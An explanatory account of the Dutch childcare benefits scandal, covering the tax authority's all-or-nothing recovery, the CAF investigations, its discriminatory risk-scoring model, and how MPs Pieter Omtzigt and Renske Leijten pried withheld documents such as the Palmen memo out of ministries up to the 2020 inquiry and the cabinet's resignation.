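# How Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten exposed the Dutch childcare benefits scandal in parliament

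## How parents came to be treated as fraudsters

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), the tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of parents who received childcare benefit. Until late 2019, officials stopped parents' payments, demanded repayment of whole years of benefit over small errors, and treated many of these parents as fraudsters. This left parents with large debts, and some families spent years in poverty. Parliament received incomplete or false information about the affair. Two members of the House of Representatives, Pieter Omtzigt of the governing Christian Democrats (CDA) and Renske Leijten of the opposition Socialist Party (SP), did much to expose the facts. Prime minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

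Since 2005, childcare benefit has covered part of what parents pay for registered childcare, with a larger share for families on lower incomes. The Benefits department of the Tax and Customs Administration awarded, paid, checked and reclaimed it. The department belonged to the Ministry of Finance, where a state secretary (a junior minister) answered to parliament for it. Frans Weekers held that post until early 2014, followed by Eric Wiebes and, from October 2017, Menno Snel. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment set the conditions for the benefit. Parents who disagreed with a decision could object to the department and then go to court, with the Council of State as the highest administrative court. The House had passed the underlying law, and the political mood, especially between 2013 and 2015, favoured a hard line on fraud.

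### Payment first, checks later

*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a short inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives that heard ministers and officials under oath, gives the fullest account of how enforcement worked. The report begins with the decision to pay the benefit as an advance, based on the income and childcare that parents reported, and to settle the final amount afterwards. Until 2011, the department's computer system was so poor that it checked claims only after paying them, sometimes five years later. A parent could therefore spend the money on childcare in good faith and learn much later that the paperwork was inadequate.

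The law allowed no exceptions for such cases. In 2004 the Council of State, which also advises on bills, had recommended a hardship clause. The cabinet declined, reasoning that a department handling so many payments had to run like a machine.

In the spring of 2013 the Dutch media exposed the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a gang had collected housing and healthcare benefits using fake addresses. The response also covered childcare benefit. Weekers announced more checks before payment and warned the House that law-abiding people might have to wait longer for their money. Under a Ministry of Finance business case, the department received €25 million for extra checks and had to earn back that sum every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits. The department's management worked on that basis until 2019, so it had a budgetary reason to find errors.

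### Whole groups cut off at once

That summer the tax authority set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF) to catch "facilitators", people who organise benefit fraud through others. Municipal health inspectors, the police and other tax offices sent it tips. Many were about childminding agencies with timesheets that did not add up, incomplete contracts or too many children with one childminder.

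In practice, a tip about an agency led the Benefits department to stop payments to every parent who used it, before anyone had looked at the individual files. According to CAF's weekly reports from the autumn of 2013, officials planned to cut off one agency's customers all at once, thought it unlikely that any of them could prove their claim, and cited the maxim that payments should stop in case of doubt.

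The case that later became public, CAF 11, concerned an agency in Eindhoven. According to the National Ombudsman's *Geen powerplay maar fairplay* (2017), the department ended the benefit of about 232 families from 1 September 2014, told them by letter, and only then asked for evidence. In August it confirmed the decision for nearly all of them. In October and November it reclaimed what it had paid almost every family for the first eight months of the year, and in many cases the benefit for 2012 or 2013 as well. Yet according to the House of Representatives inquiry, the CAF investigation and consultations with fiscal investigators and prosecutors had produced no evidence of fraud at the agency.

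These parents also faced stricter checks than others. Officials asked for documents covering several years, often reviewed them again if they first found no reason to refuse the claim, and rejected claims without first asking for missing documents. According to the Tweede Kamer record, Omtzigt told the House in a 2019 debate that parents received an unexpected letter, got no explanation from the helpline, heard nothing for months, and were then asked for evidence without being told what to send.

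Officials knew that innocent parents would be hit too. Minutes of an anti-fraud management meeting in February 2014 describe a facilitator's customers as 80% wrong and 20% correct. In a group of 232 families, that ratio would mean that about 46 had done nothing wrong. The official responsible for the CAF team later testified that he had meant it as a warning. In 2015 senior officials put the "dilemma" on a list of points to raise with politicians, but after a long time it disappeared from the list. The House of Representatives inquiry found no data behind the ratio.

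### The all-or-nothing rule

If a check found even a small fault, such as a missing signature, a gap in the timesheets or an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution, the parent could lose the whole year's benefit. No statute spelled out this all-or-nothing rule. In 2009 the department asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set the benefit at zero when a parent had paid no contribution. He advised judging each case on its merits and saw room for a partial award, though he called the strict reading "arguable". The department chose the strict reading, and the Council of State upheld it for years.

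The legal reasoning had two steps. First, a parent who could not show that they had paid all the agreed childcare costs was entitled to nothing for that year, not even a share matching what they had paid. Second, the General Act on Means-Tested Benefits made a parent liable for the full amount of any advance that the department reclaimed. The Council read both steps as binding, so neither the department nor a judge could consider whether the result was proportionate.

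A case from early 2018 shows the effect of the all-or-nothing rule. The parent had paid all but €190 of the year's €17,062 in childcare costs, or 98.9%. If the benefit had been reduced in proportion to the unpaid costs, the parent would have lost about 1.1% of it. Instead, the parent lost the whole year's benefit. Because poorer families received more, they also owed more when this happened.

The department defended its severity by telling the Council of State that if overstating costs led only to a correction, applicants could gamble on escaping a check and would lose nothing if caught. In October 2019 the Council accepted that deterrence had some value but no longer thought it could justify reclaiming the entire benefit from a parent who had paid part of the costs. It reinterpreted the same provisions to allow proportionality. The earlier severity had therefore been one of several possible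 interpretations of the law, and the 2020 inquiry blamed legislators and judges for it as well as the administration.

### Malice, gross negligence and forced recovery

A parent facing a large demand could normally ask for a personal repayment plan. The tax authority based the monthly payments on what the parent could afford and stopped asking for them after two years, although it could deduct the remaining debt from benefits and tax refunds for another three years. Parents with the malice or gross negligence label could not get such a plan. They had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, so a debt of €24,000 meant €1,000 a month. If they fell behind, the tax authority could seize their car or force the sale of their home. They could also lose access to debt counselling because of the label.

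Officials labelled parents as malicious or grossly negligent with little inquiry into their intent. Under working instructions, they automatically applied the label to any case in which the reclaimed amount exceeded €10,000. A memo from February 2016 proposed a threshold of €3,000 in childcare benefit, without any verification, to clear a backlog of 7,000 requests for repayment plans. It is unclear what became of the proposal. Under the all-or-nothing rule, small faults led to reclaimed sums large enough to count as evidence of bad faith.

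In 2020 state secretary Alexandra van Huffelen reported that 25,000 to 35,000 people had received the label between 2012 and 2019. A random check of such cases suggested that 94% of the labels were unjustified. The House of Representatives inquiry repeats these figures. The 94% includes labels without clear evidence of malice, but also labels for which officials had failed to record a reason or tell the parent the grounds. It therefore measures how often the authority could not justify its accusation by the standards of 2020, not the share of people who had made no mistake.

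### Why the victim counts differ

Estimates of the number of victims range from a few hundred to tens of thousands, mainly because they count different groups. The Ombudsman counted 232 families whose benefit stopped in one operation. In December 2019, the finance minister counted 287 parents in the same case, 280 of whom had already received compensation. Other CAF cases add more victims. The all-or-nothing rule ruined a much larger group of parents without any fraud investigation, and the 25,000 to 35,000 people with the label overlap with both groups.

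The total also depends on the threshold for compensation. In March 2020 an advisory committee under the former minister Piet Hein Donner proposed payments for victims of the rigid rules who had lost at least €10,000, going back no more than five years. The cabinet dropped the time limit and lowered the threshold to €1,500, which made many more people eligible.

### The risk-classification model

Separately from CAF, the department used software to choose individual applications for checking. The Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) examined this software in its July 2020 report, *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*.

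The risk-classification model came into use in 2013. Staff trained it on past applications that they had found correct or incorrect, to produce a scorecard with points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and childcare. Each month the model applied the scorecard to new applications and changes, and gave each a score between 0 and 1, where 1 meant the highest risk that the application was incorrect. Staff said that the 100 highest-scoring applications went to an official for a manual check, but the department said elsewhere that it selected all applications scoring above 0.8 and topped up the selection with the next highest scores. The official could not see which indicators had produced the score. Parents whose applications were selected might have to wait for payment and send in documents.

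One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Lacking it raised the score, but not enough to produce a high score alone. The tax authority said the model had used this indicator since 2013, though surviving records confirm it only from March 2016. It was dropped in October 2018, after retraining showed that it no longer helped predict errors. Nationality has some bearing on entitlement, since foreign applicants need lawful residence, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that the indicator was unlawful, because a less intrusive method would have sufficed, and discriminatory, because the distinction had no objective justification.

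Press coverage tended to confuse the model's use of nationality with the separate issue of dual nationality. The model counted a Dutch citizen with a second passport simply as Dutch, though Associated Press' *Dutch watchdog* (2020) reported that the tax office had targeted people for investigation because they held two nationalities. The violation was keeping data on second nationalities, which the department should have removed in 2014 but still held for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) imposed fines totalling €2.75 million, partly for keeping this data.

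Fraud investigators, however, did look at second nationalities. When a tip came in, they requested the nationalities of everyone in the group concerned, because they thought a shared background might point to organised abuse. In one case from January 2014, the department pulled data on every benefit applicant with Ghanaian nationality, including 6,047 applicants for childcare benefit, because of suspicious tax returns from 120 to 150 people linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not establish why the search had to be so wide, and also judged the use of nationality in fraud detection discriminatory. The department ended these requests in June 2019.

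### How much of the harm came from the algorithm

Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* put the model at the centre of the scandal. It argued that using nationality as a risk factor amounted to racial profiling, that a self-learning system could reinforce its own bias, and that officials who received cases without reasons could not act as a real check. The regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, called the case an example of how "unlawful processing with an algorithm" had violated the right to non-discrimination, as quoted in *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*, a notice from the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

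The discrimination finding is solid, but it does not establish that the model caused most of the parents' ruin. The department adopted the all-or-nothing rule in 2009, four years before the model existed. CAF 11 parents lost their benefit because of the agency they used. The tax authority told the regulator that the model never selected CAF cases, although investigators occasionally looked up risk scores to add to a tip they already had. At 100 applications a month, the model would have sent about 8,400 to manual checks in seven years. Even if every check had led to a malice or gross negligence label, most of the 25,000 to 35,000 labels would have had another origin. The 8,400 figure is a rough ceiling, and it would be higher if the department checked every application with a risk score above 0.8.

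A parent whom the model selected could lose a year's benefit over any small fault an official then found, because of the all-or-nothing rule. Non-Dutch parents were more likely to be selected. The number of them who went on to face a repayment demand would settle the argument, but the 2020 inquiry could not supply it because its terms of reference excluded risk profiles based on nationality.

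## How the two MPs sought information and how it was withheld

From October 2017 Omtzigt's party colleague Wopke Hoekstra was minister of Finance, so Omtzigt's questions embarrassed his own side. DutchNews' *Ministers face fresh accusations of misleading MPs over child benefit scandal* (2021) reported from cabinet minutes that Hoekstra had told colleagues about unsuccessful attempts to make Omtzigt see reason. Leijten, in opposition, could attack ministers freely, but she usually needed votes from coalition parties to make the House insist on an answer.

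### A wrong answer in 2017

MPs had been asking about the affair for years before it became a political crisis in 2019. In a committee debate in February 2020, Leijten recalled questions from 2014, to which the government had replied that parents could object and appeal. Omtzigt said in the same debate that in July 2017 he had asked state secretary Wiebes whether abruptly stopping and reclaiming benefit in 2014 had done needless serious harm to parents or childcare organisations, and to how many. Both statements are in the record of the debate published by the Tweede Kamer (House of Representatives), *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2020).

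The National Ombudsman published his report on the CAF 11 families in August 2017, before Wiebes had answered. He found that the Benefits department had treated the parents unfairly and handled their objections far too slowly, and he recommended apologies and compensation. But in September Wiebes told the House that there was no evidence of needless harm. Three years later, under oath, he called that answer incomprehensible and idiotic. According to the House of Representatives inquiry, nobody had told him that the department's legal specialist had already recommended compensation in March 2017.

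Wiebes's successor, Snel, accepted his officials' assurance that the department had changed its methods in 2016. Parents who proved to be entitled to the benefit got an apology and could apply individually for damages. Snel regarded CAF 11 as an isolated case that the department had largely resolved.

### From general questions to named files

Any MP can put written questions to a minister without majority support, but the answer depends on what officials find and pass on. Omtzigt ran into this problem when he sought the tax authority's internal evaluations of CAF cases. In June 2018 he asked whether an evaluation existed and was told there was none. In September it turned out that there was one, but the ministry called it an internal document. In February 2019 he asked about evaluations of other cases and was told there were no clear records. In March he supplied a list of cases himself,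 and the ministry refused to release the evaluations, calling them confidential supervisory information. It emerged only in November 2019, through a freedom-of-information request, that the evaluations were stored together on a computer drive. There were fifteen, mostly short factual descriptions of what had happened. Omtzigt said that he and Leijten understood the scale of the problem as soon as they read them.

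Debates forced the state secretary to respond in person, but promises made there could take months to carry out. On 21 March 2019 Snel, who had begun to doubt that CAF 11 was an isolated case, promised that the Central Government Audit Service would look into other CAF cases. In early July the service still had no final assignment, and it started work in September.

The first real change of view came when questions from journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws led the Ministry of Finance to review the CAF 11 case. On 4 June 2019 Snel and Jaap Uijlenbroek, the director general of the tax authority, realised that officials had wrongly treated the parents in the case as potential fraudsters. A week later Snel wrote to the House that he was determined to put matters right. He left the form of compensation to the Donner committee, which he had set up in May.

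Omtzigt now asked for files by name. His questions of 1 July, *Vragen van het lid Omtzigt (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2019), listed two early versions of the CAF 11 case description, the audit service's assignment, reports of visits to childminders in November 2013, and inventories of what IT auditors had found on the department's drives, including one listing 480 documents. He also used the ministry's earlier admissions. Officials had cut off more than 300 families after visiting sixteen childminders, and Snel had admitted that the visits produced no evidence of fraud at any of them. The case description dated the original tips to 2013, but they came from 2011 and officials had dealt with them by 2013.

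Three days later, in the debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2019), Omtzigt invoked Article 68 of the constitution to demand these files. He complained that a logbook of the whole case had surfaced only two days earlier, after about fifteen requests. Leijten said that ministers had lied to the House and silenced it, because MPs who read documents in confidence could not then speak about them. She wanted all the parents compensated, including those who had paid without objecting, and every official who had worked on the case removed from it.

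The two MPs then went through the standing committee on Finance, which could make requests in the name of the House. On 23 September they jointly proposed that Snel immediately hand over all the CAF 11 documents that MPs had requested but not received. Rutte's party, the VVD, backed them, as did the PVV, PvdA, PvdD and 50PLUS, according to the letter the committee's clerk sent the next day, Weeber's *Verzoek van de leden Omtzigt (CDA) en Leijten (SP)* (2019). Snel did not reply, and on 9 October the clerk sent a reminder, Weeber's *Herhaald verzoek tot het per ommegaande verstrekken van documenten* (2019).

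Leijten had less success on her own. In October Snel told her that she would get the remaining answers to her written questions when he published documents under the freedom-of-information act. She then received about 300 pages and had to look for the answers herself. A majority of the House accepted this procedure. When she raised it with Omtzigt in February 2020, he said he could imagine simultaneous publication for large quantities of documents, but that a few specific evaluations should have gone straight to the House.

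The SP published a collection of parents' cases in late August 2019, and on 24 October the Finance committee asked for details of the "malice or gross negligence" label. Officials explained to Snel how they applied the label only after that request. He had allowed forced recovery to continue in the other CAF cases that summer, but suspended it in early November at the insistence of the House.

On 14 November the House adopted a motion by Omtzigt and others requiring a full account of who had taken which decision in CAF cases, when and on what information, and which actions had been unlawful. Five days later the Finance committee gave Snel until 22 November to send the outstanding files and until 29 November for the account, according to the Vaste commissie voor Financiën's *Besluitenlijst van de extra procedurevergadering van dinsdag 19 november 2019* (2019). Snel had just reported that his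 officials had found additional documents while processing a freedom-of-information request.

The House did not receive the timeline until 28 April 2020. It was a spreadsheet converted to PDF in 3.5-point type, with dead links and missing text, according to *Vragen van het lid Omtzigt (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, an exchange of written questions and answers (Omtzigt and Van Huffelen, 2021). Snel had resigned on 18 December 2019, and two state secretaries had divided his work, with Alexandra van Huffelen taking over benefits and customs.

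### Grounds for refusal

The ministry often described documents instead of releasing them. In June 2019 Omtzigt asked for emails about the instructions to the IT auditors who were searching for CAF 11 files. Snel replied that under his usual rules he would share the information in the emails, but not the emails themselves. In September a freedom-of-information release revealed that an official had written to colleagues that they had removed a passage on access rights from the auditors' draft report, partly because the ministry might have to disclose it. Snel's letter to the House that day said only that the subject added nothing to the search and that the auditors had been consulted. In *Vragen van de leden Omtzigt (CDA) en Leijten (SP)* (2019), the two MPs pointed out that access rights showed who could have altered or deleted files. They asked for the original documents, which had repeatedly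 contained more than the ministry's descriptions.

The government's most common legal ground for withholding information was that it had to protect officials' personal policy views. The freedom-of-information act allowed it to withhold such views when they appeared in documents written for internal deliberation, and the cabinet applied the same reasoning to parliament. This practice became known as the Rutte doctrine. The two MPs noted that the cabinet treated every draft report as a personal policy view. Interior minister Raymond Knops acknowledged in the February 2020 debate that blacking out the opinions in a released document could leave almost nothing to read.

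Some of the delay came from poor information management, which the House of Representatives inquiry found at every ministry it examined. Even the inquiry committee received documents late or incomplete. But the inquiry also found that officials had supplied information selectively to achieve a particular legal or political outcome. It accepted that protecting "personal policy views" could be legitimate, but concluded that the government regularly interpreted the term too broadly.

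### The dispute over Article 68

Under Article 68, ministers and state secretaries must give the House the information any member requests, unless this conflicts with the interest of the state. In 2002 the cabinet accepted that this duty covered documents. But in a letter of November 2019, Knops wrote that documents about internal deliberation did not become part of the debate with the House. Four professors advising the House read this as a new and much broader ground for refusal.

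In the February 2020 debate, Omtzigt said that he did not need to know what official A or B had recommended, and that the cabinet could black out such passages. But he objected to the withholding of whole documents. If a ministry could withhold anything it had marked as internal, MPs could not check whether the mark was justified. His example was the CAF evaluations, which were largely factual and which the ministry had refused to release for well over a year.

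Knops answered that officials must be free to contradict their minister in private. If their opinions became part of the public debate, he argued, MPs could play officials off against the minister, who alone answers to parliament. The cabinet therefore gave the House a neutral summary of the arguments behind a decision. He denied that his letter had changed the policy and said that internal deliberation was not a general ground for refusal. But he also said that Article 68 did not give immediate access to documents, and that he might release more if the House rather than a single MP asked.

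His argument is a reasonable defence of blacking out opinions, but it does not explain why the ministry withheld factual evaluations. It also depends on ministers' summaries being accurate, and in September 2017 Wiebes had given the House an answer that was plainly wrong.

On 20 February 2020, nine MPs from coalition and opposition parties, with Omtzigt as first signatory, tabled two motions, both titled *Motie van het lid Omtzigt c.s*. In the first (Omtzigt, Van Weyenberg and colleagues, 2020), they asked the government to confirm that an individual MP must receive specific documents within a reasonable time unless the interest of the state prevents it. In the second (Omtzigt, Van Weyenberg and colleagues, 2020), they asked it to send internal documents with personal policy views removed. The VVD signed neither motion. The second was a compromise, and the Palmen memo exposed its weakness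 eight months later.

### The Palmen memo

Sandra Palmen was the Benefits department's technical coordinator, the lawyer responsible for making sure it applied the law correctly. In a memo of 13 March 2017, she advised its management team to uphold the complaint about CAF 11 and offer the parents compensation. She asked how the department could have stopped 300 people's benefits on the wrong legal ground and without working instructions, and why nobody had dealt with their objections for two years. The management team discussed the memo but decided instead to keep investigating the parents individually before offering them anything.

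The memo came up again in the first week of June 2019, when officials were preparing Snel's letter to the House. The first set of factsheets, dated 5 June, mentioned it. According to the House of Representatives inquiry, Snel received that set and discussed it the same morning. An action list of 6 June included a task for the tax authority to find out where, and with whom, the department had discussed the memo in 2017. The next versions of the factsheets no longer mentioned the memo. Van Huffelen later said that the factsheets were working documents whose contents kept changing, and that Snel had never seen the memo itself.

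Officials showed the memo to the Central Government Audit Service but not to the Donner committee, which was advising on compensation for these parents. The director of the Benefits department testified that the committee had wanted only the documents it asked for. The memo was also missing from the timeline that the House received in April 2020, although the motion of 14 November 2019 had demanded a full account. Van Huffelen agreed with Omtzigt that this was a serious omission.

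On 14 October 2020 Van Huffelen sent Omtzigt documents he had requested. Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief over verzoek Omtzigt om documenten over de kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire* lists the factsheets of 11 June 2019 among them. In a committee debate the next day, Omtzigt asked for the 2017 memo. She sent it on 20 October, with Palmen's personal policy views hidden in line with cabinet policy.

In her covering letter, Directoraat-Generaal Toeslagen's *Verzoek documenten bij AO 15 oktober 2020* (2020), Van Huffelen summarised much of the missing advice, including the recommendation to compensate the parents, and called it a very apt analysis. MPs therefore knew the gist of the memo from October, but they could not read Palmen's own words, including her judgement that the department had acted reprehensibly. With the same letter, Van Huffelen enclosed another internal memo without blacking out any opinions,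 partly because no single official could be identified from them. She refused to release a draft of Snel's June 2019 letter because it was a draft.

In their second motion in February, the MPs had asked for the document without the opinions. Leaving out opinions works for a factual evaluation, but the advice is the most important part of a legal memo. Van Huffelen sent the full text only after the advice had been read out at a public hearing of the inquiry in November 2020.

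Omtzigt asked 26 follow-up questions on 23 December. In her reply of 18 January 2021, Van Huffelen agreed that acting on the memo would have prevented a great deal of misery, but she declined to give a meeting-by-meeting account of what officials had discussed in June 2019. The next day Rutte promised Omtzigt an outside investigation, according to its terms of reference, *Onderzoeksopdracht ‘memo Palmen’* (2021). The accountancy firm PwC carried out the investigation.

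Before PwC had finished, Trouw and RTL Nieuws published their own reconstruction. Uijlenbroek and Manon Leijten, the ministry's top official, who shares the MP's surname, had both testified that they did not know of the memo. NL Times' *Top officials lied in childcare allowance scandal investigation* (2021) reported that the journalists concluded both had lied, because the memo had come up in the crisis talks of June 2019. In a House debate that year, recorded by the Tweede Kamer, an MP quoted a request not to archive the memo or spread it further. The same MP said the memo was why the word "unlawful" disappeared from Snel's June 2019 letter.

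PwC's September 2021 report did not find that anyone had deliberately withheld the memo. Emails seemed to imply that staff had knowingly kept it out of the archive, but they gave the investigators a different explanation, according to answers published by the Tweede Kamer. The investigators also noted that the draft factsheet mentioning the memo was still in the archive, which counted against a cover-up. When MPs asked whether the ministry had pressed for a milder text, PwC (2021) denied it and attributed the late changes to comments from the ministry, replies from the people involved and its own quality checks. PwC's finding does not settle whether officials withheld the memo deliberately, since it rests partly on the word of those under investigation.

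In December 2022 the Public Prosecution Service confirmed that it was investigating possible perjury but did not name a suspect. Both officials said they did not know of the investigation or were not involved in it, and Manon Leijten added that nobody had questioned her, according to NL Times' *Officials in childcare benefits scandal investigated for lying to Parliament committee* (2022). It is unclear how the investigation ended.

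### Who exposed the scandal

DutchNews credits Omtzigt and Renske Leijten with leading the campaign to investigate the tax office. They did lead it in parliament, but much of their evidence came from others, above all Eva González Pérez, a lawyer in Eindhoven. She had a personal stake in the case because her husband ran the childminding agency in CAF 11. In 2014 she began helping the agency's customers write objections. She then took their cases to court, where she discovered that the department's files were incomplete. Farid Azarkan, an MP for the opposition party DENK, told the House in July 2019 that she had also kept MPs informed and persuaded the Ombudsman to investigate. The Ombudsman's 2017 report was the first official finding that the department had wronged a whole group of parents.

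Leijten said in the same debate that one or more tax authority officials had gone to court with material that cleared the parents, after the department had left it out of the files. The authority responded with disciplinary measures.

Jan Kleinnijenhuis of Trouw and Pieter Klein of RTL Nieuws made the case national news, and questions from their newsrooms led the ministry to change its view in June 2019. Azarkan worked closely with the two MPs in the weeks before Snel resigned. In November the Finance committee asked the three to draft its written questions for the coming debate and to prepare a hearing with the Ombudsman, the Court of Audit and law professors.

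## The 2020 inquiry and the cabinet's resignation

By the spring of 2020 the cabinet had agreed to compensate parents, but nobody had established which ministers and senior officials had known how harshly the Benefits department treated parents, or why the harsh treatment had lasted so long. On 27 May Bart Snels, an MP for the green party GroenLinks (not the former state secretary Menno Snel), proposed a parliamentary inquiry. The House voted for it on 2 June. On 2 July it set up a committee of eight MPs, chaired by Chris van Dam of the CDA. The committee had to report before Christmas.

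### Powers and limits

The House chose the short form of inquiry, which it had used only twice before. It is legally identical to a full inquiry, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Juridische analyse inzake niet voldoen aan vordering enquêtecommissie* (2023). The committee could demand documents from ministries and question witnesses under oath.

The committee's terms of reference narrowed its powers. It asked eight ministries for papers on the ministerial anti-fraud committee that Rutte had chaired from 2013 and on the response to the Ombudsman's 2017 report. It requested only papers that had reached a deputy director general or above, so the search could miss a warning that had stopped lower in the hierarchy. From 16 to 26 November it questioned ministers, officials and other insiders in public. Sandra Palmen joined the list of witnesses after her memo emerged.

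The inquiry covered the years from 2013 to November 2019 and some earlier history of the all-or-nothing rule. It excluded lower-ranking officials, blacklists, risk profiles that used nationality, and compensation after November 2019. In February 2021 the House voted for a second inquiry to fill some of these gaps.

The committee's remit also excluded parliament's own role, although the committee could mention it where relevant. Klaas Dijkhoff, leader of the VVD's MPs, raised this omission in the debate of 19 January 2021, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag van de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag*. He said that the House had helped to write the laws and that, after the Bulgarian fraud, MPs had demanded extra checks on applicants from abroad. He apologised to the parents on behalf of his parliamentary party.

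### A campaigner among the investigators

Renske Leijten sat on the committee for the SP, but Omtzigt was not a member. Her appointment is open to criticism, because a judge with her history would have to step aside. She had already accused ministers of lying and called for the removal of the officials on the CAF 11 case. She had also taken part in the events under investigation. The evidence included the SP's collection of parents' cases and a motion of 4 November 2019 in which she, Omtzigt and the VVD's Helma Lodders had demanded an end to forced recovery in CAF cases. At the hearings she asked Manon Leijten, the former top official at Finance, why recovery had continued that summer.

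A parliamentary inquiry, however, is a form of political oversight and, unlike a court, cannot punish anyone. Most of the other committee members had loyalties too. Vice-chair Attje Kuiken belonged to the Labour party (PvdA), as did Lodewijk Asscher, the former minister of Social Affairs. Jeroen van Wijngaarden was from Rutte's VVD, Salima Belhaj from Snel's D66, and Van Dam from Hoekstra's CDA. Leijten also knew the case well, which mattered because the committee had less than six months to finish.

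The committee's findings suggest that Leijten did not dictate them. The committee concluded that the House had received false information, but it did not adopt her charge that ministers had lied, and it recorded that several of them had not known how the department worked in practice. Her role could still look partial, because in July 2021 she opened the debate on the committee's report as the SP's speaker, judging the cabinet on the basis of an investigation she had helped carry out.

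Omtzigt helped the inquiry from outside the committee. Leijten told the Tweede Kamer in 2021 that the committee did not have the Palmen memo at first, and that it came to light because he kept asking questions. The committee then sent the ministry a supplementary demand.

### The committee's own search for documents

The committee sent its demands for documents on 14 July 2020 with a deadline of 1 September. It reluctantly allowed ministries to deliver them as late as 1 October if they could not do so sooner. The Ministry of Finance delivered six folders on 1 September, fourteen on 15 September, ten on 1 October and a last small batch on 10 November, six days before the hearings. It blamed the delay on the size and timing of the demands. The committee did not accept this explanation, because the demands were specific and several earlier investigations had required the ministry to look for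 such papers, according to the House of Representatives report. Officials had also blacked out passages that concerned the inquiry.

The committee had particular trouble obtaining ministers' handwritten comments, which it had explicitly requested because they could show what a minister had read and decided. The first batches from Social Affairs contained very few comments and no minutes of meetings between politicians and senior officials, so the committee had to repeat its request. Rutte's ministry supplied papers with underlined passages and said it had found no comments. Rutte testified that his staff was too small to put everything on paper and did almost everything verbally.

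A week before the committee published its report, officials informally gave it papers with handwritten notes by the state secretary of Finance. Until then, the committee had received only drafts without the notes. The annotated versions had turned up because of a freedom-of-information request, even though a parliamentary inquiry has much stronger powers than a member of the public.

The ministry also released documents under freedom-of-information requests on 10 and 17 November, just before and during the hearings, without warning the committee. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2021), the cabinet attributed the delay to the number of documents officials still had to assess. It also said the state secretary had sped up another request after learning it might overlap with the inquiry. These explanations may account for the timing of the releases, but they do not explain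 the missing notes.

The committee said it could not assume it had received everything or rule out gaps in its reconstruction. In July 2021, Leijten and Van Dijk asked for parliament's lawyer to check whether the ministries had fully met the committee's demands (*Motie van de leden Leijten en Inge van Dijk*, 2021).

### Failures in all three branches of the state

On 17 December 2020 the committee presented its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which concluded that the administration, the legislators and the courts had breached basic principles of the rule of law. In *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*, Van Dam (2020) said that all three had reason to examine their own conduct.

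The administration had treated childcare benefit as a mass process and ignored individual circumstances. The cabinet and parliament had passed rigid laws. In 2005 MPs had drafted an amendment to add a hardship clause but never put it to a vote. For years the administrative courts had upheld harsher decisions than the law required, and had found reasons not to apply the principles of good administration that should have protected parents.

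The committee's criticism of the courts is the most disputed. Bert Marseille, a professor of administrative law, told the committee that judges would have accepted a milder approach if the department had chosen one. For example, if a parent received €10,000 in benefit and could not account for 10% of the required contribution, the department could have reclaimed only €1,000. Sjoerd Zijlstra, another law professor, thought it possible but unlikely that the Council of State would have changed its interpretation earlier if the department had asked it to. Nobody can test these predictions, because the department never tried a substantially milder policy. Silvis, the procurator general at the Supreme Court, wrote in *Aangifte tegen bewindspersonen in de Toeslagenaffaire* that the committee's criticism did not do justice to the legal dilemma the judges had faced.

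### What the ministers knew

State secretary Weekers started the harder line on benefit fraud and approved of CAF's focus on fraudulent agencies. He knew early that parents faced large repayment demands. In late 2012 officials advised him not to reclaim every year's benefit from parents at De Appelbloesem, an agency suspected of fraud. He preferred a still milder solution, in which parents would only pay their missing contributions. That December the Council of State upheld full recovery. His officials told him he no longer had a legal alternative, and he gave in. He testified that he had not known the department stopped benefits for whole groups before checking individual parents.

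Asscher, the minister of Social Affairs from 2012 to 2017, read in early 2013 that De Appelbloesem parents had to repay large sums, but asked no further questions. Letters from and on behalf of victims followed in December 2013 and June 2014. He also approved a project to drive bad childminding agencies out of business, partly by stopping benefits for parents with faulty records. He said he had not realised that this meant pursuing the agencies through the parents.

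The best chance to end the all-or-nothing rule came in late 2014, when tax officials proposed that parents who had not paid their contribution should repay only that amount. Weekers's successor, Wiebes, supported the idea and was willing to discuss it with Asscher if their officials could not agree. In 2015 officials at Social Affairs opposed a change, Wiebes's own officials did not raise it with him again, and neither he nor Asscher proposed one. Wiebes learned from the Ombudsman's report in August 2017 how the department had treated the CAF 11 parents.

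Snel knew of that report soon after he took office, but did not change his view of CAF 11 until June 2019. According to a memo he received on 23 August 2019, other CAF cases involved 8,405 parents, of whom 4,527 had outstanding tax or benefit debts. His officials advised against suspending debt recovery for all of them, partly because people might take it as an admission that those cases had gone wrong too. Snel followed the advice. In November he gave way and suspended recovery in every benefit case, and he testified that this had taken pressure from the House.

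Tamara van Ark, state secretary for Social Affairs, had noticed many large repayment demands after taking office in October 2017, but thought they were a normal result of paying the benefit in advance. She learned about CAF 11 in September 2018. Rutte and finance minister Hoekstra knew of the problems by May 2019, when the cabinet began to discuss them regularly.

Rutte's earlier role was less direct. The anti-fraud committee he chaired had called for a hard line against fraud, using all possible means, though its late-2013 letter to the House distinguished deliberate fraud from honest mistakes. It did not specifically discuss the Benefits department's methods. Rutte acknowledged at his hearing that its emphasis on toughness might have made staff feel they could cross boundaries.

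Much of this account depends on what ministers said they did not know. The committee could compare their testimony with written memos, but it did not have all the memos, and Rutte's ministry kept few records of conversations. The committee's conclusions are firmer where a document shows that a minister received a warning than where a minister said he had never heard of a practice.

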